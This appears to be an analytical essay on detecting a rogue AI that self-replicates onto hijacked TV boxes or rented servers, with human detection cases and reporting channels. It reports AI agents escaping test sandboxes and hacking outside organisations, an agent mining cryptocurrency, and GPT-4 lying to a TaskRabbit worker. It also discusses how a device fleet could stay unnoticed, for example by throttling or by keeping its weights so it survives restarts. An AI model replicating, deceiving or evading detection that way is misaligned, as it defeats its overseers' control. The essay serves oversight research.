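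GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so instead of copying itself, it ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on each simulated device. Models small enough for cheap devices still made too many mistakes to complete the whole process, so no model in the tests could both spread reliably and run on the machines it spread to.

The simulated devices were also easier targets than real ones. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps and did not demonstrate spread through commercial data centres. Anthropic describes the success rate as an upper limit on real-world success.

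Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if these models keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast relies on a general index of AI capability, which may not track this skill closely. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to get past the security that the test left out.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He found the paper interesting but detected some "vendor exaggeration" in it. He is right about the present, since the tests don't show an AI that could survive on household devices today. His objection is weaker against the forecast, because small models have been improving quickly.

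Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because such an AI could improvise new ways to take over devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that nobody yet knows how likely this is (quoted in Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

### How much two million TV boxes could do

To estimate what a large fleet of hijacked devices would be worth to an AI, Anthropic used the size of a real botnet. Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them Android TV boxes. (Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* gives a slightly lower figure of 1.8 million for 2025.) If every 15 boxes ran one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model:

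- 2,000,000 boxes ÷ 15 = about 133,000 copies
- 133,000 copies × 0.39 tokens per second = about 52,000 tokens per second

Anthropic puts that at no more than about 40 H100s. Tom's Hardware calls the comparison very messy, but the errors are more likely to overstate the botnet's computing power. The 15 boxes shared a fast local network, while hijacked boxes in 15 different homes would have to send each result over the internet.

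The electricity use is less certain. A box of this kind might draw about 5 watts while working hard, and its power adapter typically can't supply more than about 10. At 5 watts each, the comparison looks like this:

| | One TV box | Two million TV boxes | 40 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 5 W | 10 MW | 40 kW |
| Electricity per month | 3.6 kWh | 7.2 million kWh | 29,000 kWh |
| Computing, in H100s | 0.00002 | 40 at most | 40 |
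| Location | one living room | two million homes | one room with five servers |

The fleet would therefore use 250 times as much electricity as the H100s to do the same work, or 500 times as much if each box drew 10 watts. Koopmanschap and Barten think people could recognise a single site from outside if it drew about 10 MW. The same load spread over two million homes would be almost impossible to see, but it would give the AI only as much computing as H100s drawing 40 kW. The Bitcoin machines at one of the rented Johor premises drew more than 40 kW.

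Spreading out therefore hides the trace but greatly reduces what the AI can do. Matching 10,000 H100s, the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, would take 500 million boxes even if they could work together efficiently, which they couldn't over home internet connections. The fleet would be better at running many copies of the AI at once, but each copy would be so slow that it would struggle with any task with a deadline.

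An AI with money would have little reason to hijack devices, since forty H100s would cost about $920,000 at the average price of Hsu's smuggled chips. A fleet of hijacked devices would mainly appeal to an AI that couldn't buy or rent computing, or that cared more about surviving than about getting much done. Police can raid a room with five servers, but Zhou and Freeman point out that such a fleet has no central point to shut off.

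The fleet could also grow faster than its slowness suggests, because every new copy could help infect more devices. At the speed of the TV boxes, the small model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that a single agent would need around 6,300 years to infect two million devices, even at 28 hours each. If the number of copies instead doubled every three days and nobody removed any, the fleet would reach that size in about two months, after 21 doublings.

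### What the owner of a device might notice

The owner of one hijacked TV box would have few signs to notice. Running the box at 5 watts all month would cost about 54 cents at 15 cents per kWh, and the owner was probably paying part of that already, because people tend to leave these boxes plugged in. Most have no fan, so there would be nothing to hear. The box would feel warmer, but the owner would probably miss this because few people touch the box behind their television.

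*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of the heat. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on the cheap single-board computer that runs part of his house. The board warmed from 54 to 68 degrees and kept doing its normal job. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than thirty times as fast as Anthropic's 15 boxes together.

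It was also much less capable. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for anything else. When he asked for the garage light, which wasn't on the list, it produced a command to switch the light on, though he had not connected it to any real lights. He had a version four times the size ready to try, but his script blocked it from loading because it would have left less than a gigabyte of memory for the board's normal work.

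The same trade-off would apply to a hijacked device. A model small enough to leave plenty of capacity for the device's own work may be too weak to keep itself running, while a bigger one could make films stutter or menus freeze. Slowness is probably the first trace an owner would notice, but it is weak evidence because cheap TV boxes are often slow. The owner would be more likely to restart the box or throw it away than to call an expert, though throwing it away would still remove that part of the AI.

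Existing botnets suggest that most owners of hijacked devices notice nothing. Centrum.cz cites the security journalist Brian Krebs, who described millions of TV boxes relaying strangers' internet traffic without their owners' knowledge. But relaying traffic takes very little processing, so a box running an AI model around the clock would be somewhat easier to notice.

More powerful devices leave stronger traces. Anthropic's hardware tests included a PC with an RTX 4090, a gaming card that can draw 450 watts. It has enough memory for a compressed copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, so one hijacked PC could do the work of the 15 boxes much faster. At full power, the card would use about 324 kWh a month and add nearly $50 to the bill at the same price. Its fans would be loud, and anyone playing a game on the PC would notice it running badly. The AI could run only when nobody was using the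 PC, or keep the card below full power, but it would then lose some of the extra computing power that made the PC worth hijacking.

### How people discovered real intrusions

Five servers with eight H100s each would give an AI as much computing power as the whole Kimwolf-sized fleet. Companies watch servers like these more closely than people watch their TV boxes, but AI models have been getting better at breaking into them in tests. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, instructed models to hack another computer on a test network and copy themselves onto it. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

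Palisade had planted weaknesses for the models to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks a company with even moderate monitoring would catch a large model copying itself, because sending 100 gigabytes across the network for every new host would be easy to notice.

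He has network administrators in mind. Someone standing in the server room would find the activity much harder to notice. A busy AI server draws several kilowatts more than an idle one, but a data centre may draw thousands, and its technicians expect the machines to be hot and loud. If the server was already busy, there might be no change at all. A customer renting the server might notice a higher bill, unless the AI used only capacity the customer had already paid for.

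When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the reported evidence was all digital, and there is no sign that anyone noticed anything physical. The agents had first escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI called the episode "unprecedented", according to Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. The Record describes how Hugging Face's security team investigated by studying the attack commands and malicious code. The team first tried leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team switched to an open model on its own machines.

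OpenAI later acknowledged that the same agent had broken into several other services. The delay was longer in another suspected case. DoNews reports that in September 2026 investigators blamed OpenAI's agents for a May attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, though RubyGems had not confirmed this.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first announcement, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations. According to the headline of another article, Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), two of the three victims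 had not noticed. Three is a small sample, but these organisations had access to their own logs, and a neighbour would have had far less evidence.

Anthropic could find these incidents because it had transcripts of what its models had done. A rogue AI running on hijacked machines would leave no transcripts with its developer, so a similar search would miss it. The agents in these incidents were also working on tasks people had given them, and may have made little effort to hide.

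The closest known example of an AI taking computing power for an unauthorised purpose comes from China. In a December 2025 study, scientists linked to the cloud company Alibaba wrote that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency, according to Live Science. A firewall, which screens network traffic, alerted the team to suspicious connections from its training servers.

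Hidden cryptocurrency mines in Malaysia heated buildings that should have been cold, but this agent used servers already installed for heavy computing. In general, an AI running without permission inside its developer's own data centre adds nothing a neighbour could see.

Outsiders can sometimes catch an agent without the developer's records. Symantec, a security company, caught a human-built agent called "Skynet" with a decoy server, a machine that exists to attract intruders, though the evidence was again digital. Nobody has an ordinary reason to use a decoy, so almost any visitor is suspicious, which largely avoids the problem of low base rates. A decoy can only catch an agent that happens to try to access it, but an AI that kept spreading to new machines would run that risk repeatedly.

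### What internet providers can see and do

Internet providers can notice a hijacked household device more easily than its owner can, because they carry its traffic and can compare it with traffic from thousands of other customers. They also know the customer's address. Tom's Hardware argues that an AI fleet would be very easy to detect, since it would have to send multi-gigabyte models to new devices and keep machines sharing a model in constant contact.

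This may be too optimistic for a single home. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the 26-billion-parameter model takes up 13 gigabytes, so each of 15 boxes would need to download less than one gigabyte. An hour of high-definition video uses more data than that, and TV boxes routinely stream video. A TV box that kept sending data to 14 strangers' homes would be more unusual, but a provider would have to be looking for this traffic to notice it.

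Some botnets have been easy to spot for anyone who measures internet traffic. Cybernews reports that Kimwolf's devices contacted its control address so often that the address briefly passed Google on a chart of the most popular websites. An AI with no central control address wouldn't be visible in this way.

An internet provider that has identified an infected customer can act without waiting for the customer to notice. The best evidence comes from Mirai, a botnet that took over cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016. Some providers quarantined infected customers, restricting their internet access until they dealt with the problem. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 92% of these customers' infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who were not notified.

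The difference looks modest, but it could decide whether a slowly spreading AI grew or shrank. If infections cleared at a steady rate:

- with quarantine, 8% remained after 14 days, so the number halved about every 4 days
- without notification, 26% remained after 14 days, so the number halved about every 7 days

An AI that doubled every five days would shrink if providers quarantined their customers and grow if they did nothing. One that doubled every three days would spread faster than devices were cleaned in either case, though quarantine would also slow its spread by cutting infected devices off from new targets.

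Mirai may have been unusually easy to remove because restarting the device erased it, which probably explains why so many infections cleared without any notification. If an AI stored its weights on the device, it could come back after a restart, and the owner would have to reset the device or get rid of it. Most owners would have no reason to do either until the provider contacted them.

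## Suspicious orders and buildings: Lubbock, Reedley and Aum Shinrikyo

People have discovered dangerous projects through ordinary traces: a $435 order in Texas in 2011, a garden hose in California in 2022, and a bad smell in Japan in 1994. None of these projects involved AI, and chemicals and laboratory animals are probably easier to notice than computers. The cases are most useful for showing what happened after somebody noticed. The FBI arrested the buyer in Texas within about three weeks. In California an arrest took ten months, and in Japan the police were still preparing their raid when Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway.

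### A $435 order in Lubbock

Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, was gathering the ingredients for a bomb. By January 2011 he had two of the three main chemicals, and neither seller had reported him, according to a Time article quoted in emptywheel's *Two WMD Terrorists, the President's Daily Briefing, and Lone Wolves* (2011). FreightWaves' *Con-way Freight helps FBI arrest terror suspect* reports that he had picked up one of these orders from a Lubbock depot run by the freight company Con-way. The same depot raised the alarm about his next order.

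He placed that order with Carolina Biological Supply, a North Carolina company that sells teaching materials. The chemical was legal, and colleges routinely used it in chemistry classes. The dates below come mostly from emptywheel's *FBI Gets Its Lone Wolf, Just in Time for Patriot Debate* (2011), which summarises the FBI's sworn statement.

- 30 January: Aldawsari phones Con-way and asks the depot to hold a parcel for him.
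- By 1 February: Con-way alerts the Lubbock police, and Carolina Biological reports the order to the FBI.
- 3 February: at the FBI's request, the supplier phones Aldawsari to ask what he wants the chemical for.
- 8 February: an FBI agent phones him, posing as another of the supplier's employees.
- 14 and 17 February: agents secretly search his flat.
- 23 February: the FBI arrests him.

The first search came 13 days after the supplier's report, and the arrest 22 days after it. In between, four shifts of agents watched him around the clock.

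Aldawsari's order looked wrong because he was a private customer who wanted to collect it from a shipping company, and Carolina Biological accepted such orders only for delivery to businesses (ASIS, *Tripping Up Terrorists*, 2012). Con-way's staff knew what kinds of business normally received this product and noticed that the shipment didn't fit that pattern.

His explanation added to the suspicion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) reports that he falsely claimed a link to a university and said he wanted the chemical for "off-campus, personal research". He told the second caller that he was studying cleaning products. Agents found that he had once studied chemical engineering at Texas Tech but was no longer enrolled there. Real university credentials would have allowed him to buy the chemical, so the claim made sense, but the university could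 check it.

The supplier's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times' *FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot* (2011) that the company realised the order was suspicious a day after shipping it. The company then asked for the parcel back. Aldawsari had ordered through the website, and the sale had evidently gone through before anyone with doubts looked at it.

Accounts differ on what happened to the parcel. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon* (2011) states that Con-way returned it to the supplier. The department later said only that Con-way told Aldawsari it had done this. In a statement carried by Truckinginfo's *Con-Way Freight Helps Foil Terrorist Bomb Plot*, Con-way said that law enforcement officers came to the depot and examined the parcel, which would make sense if it was still there when Aldawsari phoned.

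The two companies probably raised the alarm separately, though this is also slightly uncertain. Truckinginfo describes separate reports, and Time says the supplier contacted the FBI in Charlotte while Con-way's warning reached Dallas through the Lubbock police. However, emptywheel points out that the FBI's statement leaves open whether agents learned of the supplier's concerns through Con-way's call. If the reports were separate, the companies detected the problem independently, because the supplier was looking at the customer and the freight company at the delivery.

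### Why a supplier knew whom to call

Both companies had prepared for an order like this. Since 2003 an FBI programme called Operation Tripwire had sent agents to talk to businesses, and by 2012 about 30 industries were taking part. Agents handed out cards describing suspicious purchases, with instructions for staff to ask customers questions and to phone the nearest counterterrorism office if something seemed wrong. An FBI official told ASIS that nothing on the cards was "earth shattering". Con-way also had its own profiles of suspicious shipments and a plan for reporting concerns to its security department.

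The training helped staff interpret what they saw, which is otherwise a local observer's hardest task. They only had to recognise that this customer, product and address didn't belong together, even if they couldn't work out what Aldawsari was making, and they already knew whom to tell.

Even so, only one of his three chemical suppliers reported him. Suppose that each sale had a one in three chance of leading to a report. The chance that at least one of three sales would do so is:

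- 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%

A project that needs several suspicious purchases is therefore much easier to catch than one that needs a single purchase. The one-in-three figure is probably too high, though, since we know about this plot only because somebody reported it. Some sellers may also have been more likely than others to notice a problem, since Carolina Biological had a rule about business addresses that made the mismatch easier to see.

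Shop staff can correctly sense that a purchase is suspicious but be mistaken about what it is for. In May 2010, three hardware shops in Virginia reported the same group of people for buying large amounts of a solvent, according to ASIS. The FBI feared a bomb but found a synthetic drug operation. John Mueller, a political scientist quoted by ASIS, thinks it is wasteful to chase every such lead, however unlikely. The Lubbock case supports chasing them, though one success can't show whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

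A company that sells AI servers is less likely to suspect a planned attack from a mismatch like this, because a customer with an odd story might be breaking export rules but is very unlikely to be building a bomb with the servers.

### A garden hose in Reedley

Reedley is a farming town of about 26,000 people in California. In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced the city's building rules, saw a green hose coming out of a hole in the side of a warehouse. *Investigation into the Reedley Biolab*, a 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, states that the building was known to have been vacant for more than a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026) adds that there was a putrid smell. Harper knocked, showed her badge and asked to come in.

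The people inside let her in. She found three women in lab coats packing goods for shipment, rows of medical freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice, which were the source of the smell. The workers were pleasant at first, but their mood changed when she asked questions. She was frightened and tried to leave without showing it.

Harper knew about buildings. She knew that the hose broke the building code, that the warehouse should have been empty and that nobody had a permit for a laboratory there. She also spotted illegal electrical wiring. She was not a biologist and didn't recognise some of the names on the vials, although she did recognise HIV. Any passer-by could have seen the hose, but most would not have known that it was a violation or had a good reason to knock.

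The laboratory belonged to Universal Meditech, which later used the name Prestige Biotech. Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen with a Canadian arrest warrant against him, ran it under the name David He. According to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*, the company imported faulty Covid tests from China and sold them as American-made, taking nearly $4 million for more than a million tests.

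The congressional report doesn't date the operation's arrival in Reedley, so it is hard to say how long it had gone unnoticed there. The business itself was much older. Universal Meditech received a bank transfer in June 2017, five and a half years before Harper's visit, and investigators date the test fraud from August 2020.

Outsiders had already seen inside its previous premises in Fresno, about half an hour away, after a dissatisfied customer sued and the court ordered an inspection. KTNV reports that inspectors found hundreds of boxes of Chinese tests and several refrigerators holding pathogens and toxins in drinks containers. The premises had also had a fire, which the congressional investigators think illegal wiring may have caused, and the landlord was threatening eviction. Zhu moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

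The fire, the lawsuit and the threat of eviction had only moved the activity to another town. At a press conference covered by KVPR (2023), Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, said she was proud that her city had not been content with "simply kicking them out to go elsewhere". A rogue AI whose hardware was in a rented unit could also move after an eviction, and it would have less to carry if it left the machines behind.

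### What the workers knew

The staff were almost certainly the first to notice something wrong. Evidence at Zhu's trial showed that he and his partner hired people with no relevant experience, such as phone salespeople and supermarket workers, who "would not ask any questions". Some came through a public body that finds jobs for unskilled workers and subsidises employers who hire them. Several employees testified that they had known what they were doing was wrong. They kept quiet because they needed the job and were afraid Zhu would hurt them.

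The congressional report describes other reasons for a worker to complain. The operators withheld people's pay on several occasions. One man who looked after the mice told Harper that he and his children had fallen ill at around the same time. He later stopped communicating with officials. These workers had more evidence than Luna's shop assistants in San Francisco and were treated worse, but it was a stranger who exposed the laboratory.

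The building's electricity use doesn't seem to have alerted anyone either. State and county inspectors counted 32 refrigerators and freezers. If they drew 200 watts each on average, the total was:

- 32 × 200 W = 6.4 kW, about the same as six H100-equivalents

That would be unremarkable in a working warehouse. In one that had supposedly been empty for ten years, it could have been a useful clue, but only to somebody who had the electricity record and knew the building was meant to be vacant. Harper knew about the vacancy, but came across the hose before any electricity record.

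### Ten months to an arrest

Harper reported what she had seen straight away. The rest took much longer.

- December 2022: she refers the matter to Fresno County and the FBI.
- About two months later: the FBI tells her that it has closed its investigation, because it believes there are no weapons of mass destruction on the property.
- 16 March 2023: local officials search the warehouse with an inspection warrant.
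- 21 April to 2 May: county and then state health officials inspect it.
- 2 to 4 May: the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sends a team.
- July: local officials and a contractor begin destroying the samples.
- 19 October: federal agents arrest Zhu.

Local officials told the congressional committee that the CDC had refused to speak to them and had hung up on them several times. They got a response only after they asked their member of Congress, Jim Costa, to intervene.

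The CDC team listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels but tested nothing. Many vials had no label or carried a code that nobody could decipher, and the city offered to pay for tests. In an email that the committee obtained, CDC officials wrote that they saw no urgent need for testing, because most of what they could identify was neither a serious threat to public health nor on the list of specially regulated agents.

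In July, workers clearing the site reported a freezer labelled "Ebola". They told the CDC one afternoon and got a reply the next morning, after the samples had been destroyed under a court order. The CDC official didn't remember such a label, and there was no photograph of it.

The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek. The account of the phone calls comes from local officials who were angry with the agency, and the committee exists to investigate the Chinese Communist Party, so it had reason to emphasise the danger. The committee wrote that, apart from the freezer, the labels didn't fit a biological weapons programme. But its complaint about the testing is sound, because nobody tested the vials and neither side can now show how dangerous they were.

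Each agency checked for what it had the power to act on. The FBI looked for weapons and the CDC for listed agents. Both concluded there were none, which left a city of 26,000 people with an unlicensed laboratory. The committee found that no federal body oversaw privately funded research unless it used a listed agent, and that nobody knew how many laboratories like this existed. A local official who found an unexplained room full of AI servers would probably have the same difficulty, since it would be nobody's job to find out what they were running.

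The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests, eventually made the case against Zhu. In 2026 a court found him guilty on twelve counts of fraud, selling misbranded devices and lying to the agency. The Los Angeles Times notes that prosecutors had not charged him with running an illegal laboratory, and his lawyer denies that he ran one. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports that the court has delayed his sentencing to allow a motion for a new trial. On 9 November 2026, almost four years after Harper saw the hose, state health officials were still removing material from the warehouse, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

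### The garage in Las Vegas

On 31 January 2026 police raided a house in Las Vegas and found refrigerators, a freezer, laboratory equipment and containers of unknown liquids in a locked garage. Blaze Media's *Another secret Chinese biolab found on US soil?* (2026) quotes the local sheriff, who said the items looked like those in Reedley. Officers sent samples to an FBI laboratory.

Somebody who worked at the house had tipped off the investigators. KTNV had earlier reported that a source said they fell "deathly ill" after going into the garage. Three people were renting rooms in the main house, and police don't appear to suspect them of anything. The garage next to them was locked, so the worker was better placed to notice what was in it.

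The house belonged to a company registered to David He, the name Zhu had been using in Reedley. Investigators had known that name since 2023, and property records are public, but police came to the house only after a worker's tip, 27 months after his arrest. The congressional report had reproduced a $625 receipt for setting up a "Nevada holding company", though it isn't clear that this company owned the house. Searching Nevada property records for Zhu's known names and companies would have taken little effort and might have led investigators to the garage two years earlier.

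### Aum Shinrikyo and the smell near Mount Fuji

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group led by Shoko Asahara, who predicted an apocalypse and had his followers make weapons for it. The group bought chemicals and equipment through front companies and earned money from ordinary businesses such as computer shops. Its main compound was in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji, where many residents had opposed the group for years.

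- 27 June 1994: members release sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, and eight people die.
- July 1994: villagers in Kamikuishiki complain to police about a foul smell near the compound.
- November 1994: a police laboratory finds residue linked to sarin in soil from the area.
- 1 January 1995: the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reports the finding.
- 28 February 1995: members kidnap a man in Tokyo whose sister is trying to leave the group.
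- 20 March 1995: members release sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.
- 22 March 1995: about 2,500 police officers raid the group's premises.

The subway attack came more than eight months after the villagers' complaints and eleven weeks after the newspaper report. The villagers had no way to identify a nerve agent, but they knew what the air in their village normally smelled like. The laboratory then made the identification, and by the end of 1994 the police had physical evidence linking the area around the compound to the substance used in Matsumoto.

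After the Matsumoto attack, police first suspected the wrong man. They searched the home of Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had called the emergency services when his wife was poisoned. He kept chemicals at home, and for months newspapers treated him as the likely culprit. Detectives also traced chemical purchases to companies tied to Aum, but it took time for this evidence to outweigh the suspicion of Kono.

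Japan's police structure made it harder to put the evidence together. Each prefecture has its own force, and the National Police Agency coordinates them but doesn't run ordinary investigations. Nagano's police handled the Matsumoto attack, but the compound was in Yamanashi. A third force, in Kanagawa, was investigating the unsolved disappearance of an anti-Aum lawyer and his family, whom Aum members had murdered in 1989. Tokyo's police, the largest and best-resourced force, had no case of their own until the kidnapping. Parliament changed the police law in 1996 to make it easier for a force to act outside its own area.

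Japanese law was also an obstacle, because making sarin was not a specific crime until April 1995, a month after the subway attack. Residue in the soil was therefore evidence of an offence only if police could connect it to Matsumoto or another attack. The residue was also outside the buildings, and Aum claimed that others were attacking the group with gas and accused a local businessman.

Aum was also a legally recognised religious corporation. Japan's post-war constitution strongly protects religion, partly because the pre-war government had persecuted religious groups, and officials were reluctant to appear to be doing the same. Aum made them more reluctant by suing its critics. A year before the villagers complained, residents near one of the group's buildings in Tokyo had also reported a terrible smell. Local officials asked to look inside, but the group refused. Years later, scientists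 established that the smell had come from a failed attempt to spread a biological agent.

These legal reasons are only part of the explanation, and caution and divided responsibility probably mattered more than any single rule. No law gave a religious group immunity from a criminal search, and the police were able to plan a huge raid once they could link a member to the van used in the kidnapping. They had at least two earlier sets of crimes to investigate, including the disappearance of the lawyer, whose home had contained a badge from the group.

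Another reason the police waited was that they expected nerve gas and had little protective equipment. They borrowed suits from the military and trained in them shortly before the raid. Asahara learned that a raid was likely, and Japanese courts later found that he had ordered the subway attack to disrupt it.

Aum differs from a rogue AI in one important way, in that it had thousands of devoted followers, some of them trained scientists, to do its physical work. An AI that hired strangers would have many more potential informants. Aum's legal status is a closer match, because an AI operating behind a properly registered company would also have lawyers, privacy rights and a respectable reason to refuse an inspection.

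### Where the cases part

In all three cases, local people noticed a real trace, so each case passed the first two of the four steps from trace to action. The outcomes differed after that.

| | Lubbock | Reedley | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | an order and a delivery address | a hose and a smell | a smell, then residue in soil |
| Who noticed | supplier and freight company | building-code officer | villagers, then a police laboratory |
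| Interpretation | possible bomb-making, within days | fraud, but the biological risk never settled | a link to sarin, within about four months |
| Response | arrest after 22 days | search after three months, arrest after ten | no raid before the subway attack |

The speed of the response had little to do with the strength of the trace. Aldawsari's order was the weakest evidence of the three but got the fastest response, while police in Japan had four months to act on a laboratory result. The FBI had asked companies to report this kind of purchase, and the agents who took the call could investigate it themselves. They could also get permission for secret searches from a special court. *USA v. Khalid Aldawsari* (Davis, 2014) upheld the searches on appeal. Harper, by contrast, had to persuade one agency after another that her discovery was its responsibility.

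Every suspect also learned of the suspicion before the authorities were ready to arrest anyone. In Lubbock this did little harm. The questions annoyed Aldawsari, who cancelled the order and tried another company, but agents were already watching him.

A visit or a news story can make things worse by warning the people involved if nobody is ready to follow it up. When Harper returned to the warehouse in Reedley, she found padlocks on most of the doors, and two people who were there soon left. The newspaper report in Japan did the most damage, because Aum then got rid of most of its sarin and disguised the plant as a place of worship, but kept enough of the ingredients to make more for the subway attack. An AI that could copy itself elsewhere in a few hours would need much less warning than Aum had.

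## Where a suspicion is reported and how often it is wrong

No country appears to have a public hotline for rogue AI. A technician who suspects that an AI is running the site she has just repaired would have to report it through a channel that exists mainly for something else.

| Channel | What it is for | What it could do about a quiet site that pays its bills |
|---|---|---|
| Police emergency line | Crimes and emergencies | Send an officer, usually as a low priority |
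| FBI tip line | Federal crimes and terrorism | Open an inquiry if the tip points to a federal crime |
| Electricity utility | Power theft and unsafe connections | Check the meter and find nothing wrong |
| Export-control hotline | Illegal shipments of controlled goods | Trace the chips if somebody exported them |
| California's SB 53 mechanism | Serious incidents involving the most advanced AI models | Record the report, with no clear next step |

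*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examines how American police handle reports of possible terrorism. Most departments give low priority to calls about a "suspicious person" or "suspicious activity", and a dispatcher would probably put a call about a strange room full of servers in one of those categories.

The FBI's online tip line received more than 2.3 million tips in its first eight or nine years. About 25 employees ran it, and at least two people looked at each tip. At that rate, each employee would have read roughly 90 to 100 tips every working day, with about five minutes for each. Five minutes may be enough to recognise a bomb threat, but a report about an employer nobody has met would be much harder to judge.

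The Commerce Department takes tips about illegal exports by phone and online. A warehouse worker who sees somebody covering up Nvidia labels could report it there. Reporting there would be little use against a front company that bought its chips legally and kept them in Texas, because nothing was exported.

For now, the technician would probably get further by reporting something other than AI. Fire inspectors will look into dangerous wiring, and labour inspectors into unpaid wages, whoever the employer is. Police have found terrorist plots in a similar way. Of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues examined, 12 were discovered during investigations of other crimes. In six of those, officers found the plot by chance while handling an unrelated matter, such as a traffic stop.

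### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a dedicated channel. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for AI developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". A neighbour or technician may therefore use it, but the statute recognises only four kinds of incident:

- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
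- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A rented unit full of servers would not meet the first three definitions unless it had already caused harm. The fourth might cover an AI that had deceived its developer and escaped, but the developer would have the evidence. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a technician can't tell from a server how many were used to train its model.

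Anyone using the reporting mechanism is asked for the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. The technician could give the date of her visit but would struggle to explain why the incident qualifies.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and that it is unclear what a report will lead to. The Office of Emergency Services must send its first annual report on these incidents to the state legislature by 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

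### Warning signs for loss of control

Somani and colleagues found no consensus among specialists on the best warning signs and no common framework for analysing them. They recommend protected reporting channels for employees of AI developers, which would not help a landlord or a driver who noticed something suspicious. They also advise governments to track computing resources, which is closer to a physical check because those resources are machines in buildings.

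Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War. Analysts listed warning signs in advance, such as troop deployments and build-ups of military equipment, and then looked for evidence of them. Many of the original signs were physical, but the seven proposed for AI all describe a system's behaviour, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The paper suggests looking for unauthorised resource acquisition in software requests, network connections, permissions and data transfers, but doesn't mention deliveries or electricity.

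The closest thing to an offline sign is an AI recruiting people. The paper describes a pre-release test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 lied that it had a vision impairment, which was enough to persuade the worker to solve the puzzle.

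Gruetzemacher calls detection and verification crucial but leaves both out of his plan for responding to a loss of control. He suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones. That is plausible, but a neighbour's report would have lost most of its value by then.

### How terrorist plots came to light

There is no record of tips about rogue AI to examine, so the best evidence comes from terrorism. Strom and colleagues used public sources to identify 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. The plotters carried out or attempted 18 attacks, and the authorities foiled the other 68 plots beforehand. The first clue in the foiled plots came from:

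- federal law enforcement in 20 cases
- the public in 20 cases
- state or local police in 15 cases
- intelligence agencies in 13 cases

The public supplied the first clue in 29% of foiled plots, more than the intelligence agencies did, although the agencies have probably kept some successes secret.

Many of these tips went well beyond vague suspicion, and in 12 cases a member of the public reported a specific plot. Only 10 of the 68 investigations began with a report of suspicious activity, and only one of those concerned somebody who seemed to be scouting a target. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, similarly concluded that the authorities stop most plots by obtaining precise information about a particular group, usually through domestic police and security work and rarely through analysts piecing together subtle clues.

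If the same is true of rogue AI, a tip from a hired worker would be worth far more than one from a neighbour.

Stockpiles of weapons or materials never provided the first clue to a plot in the sample, although police often found them in later searches. Strom and colleagues leave the reason open, but perhaps most people who saw a stockpile were either involved in the plot or didn't realise what it was for. The chemical order in Lubbock, just after the study period, would have been an exception.

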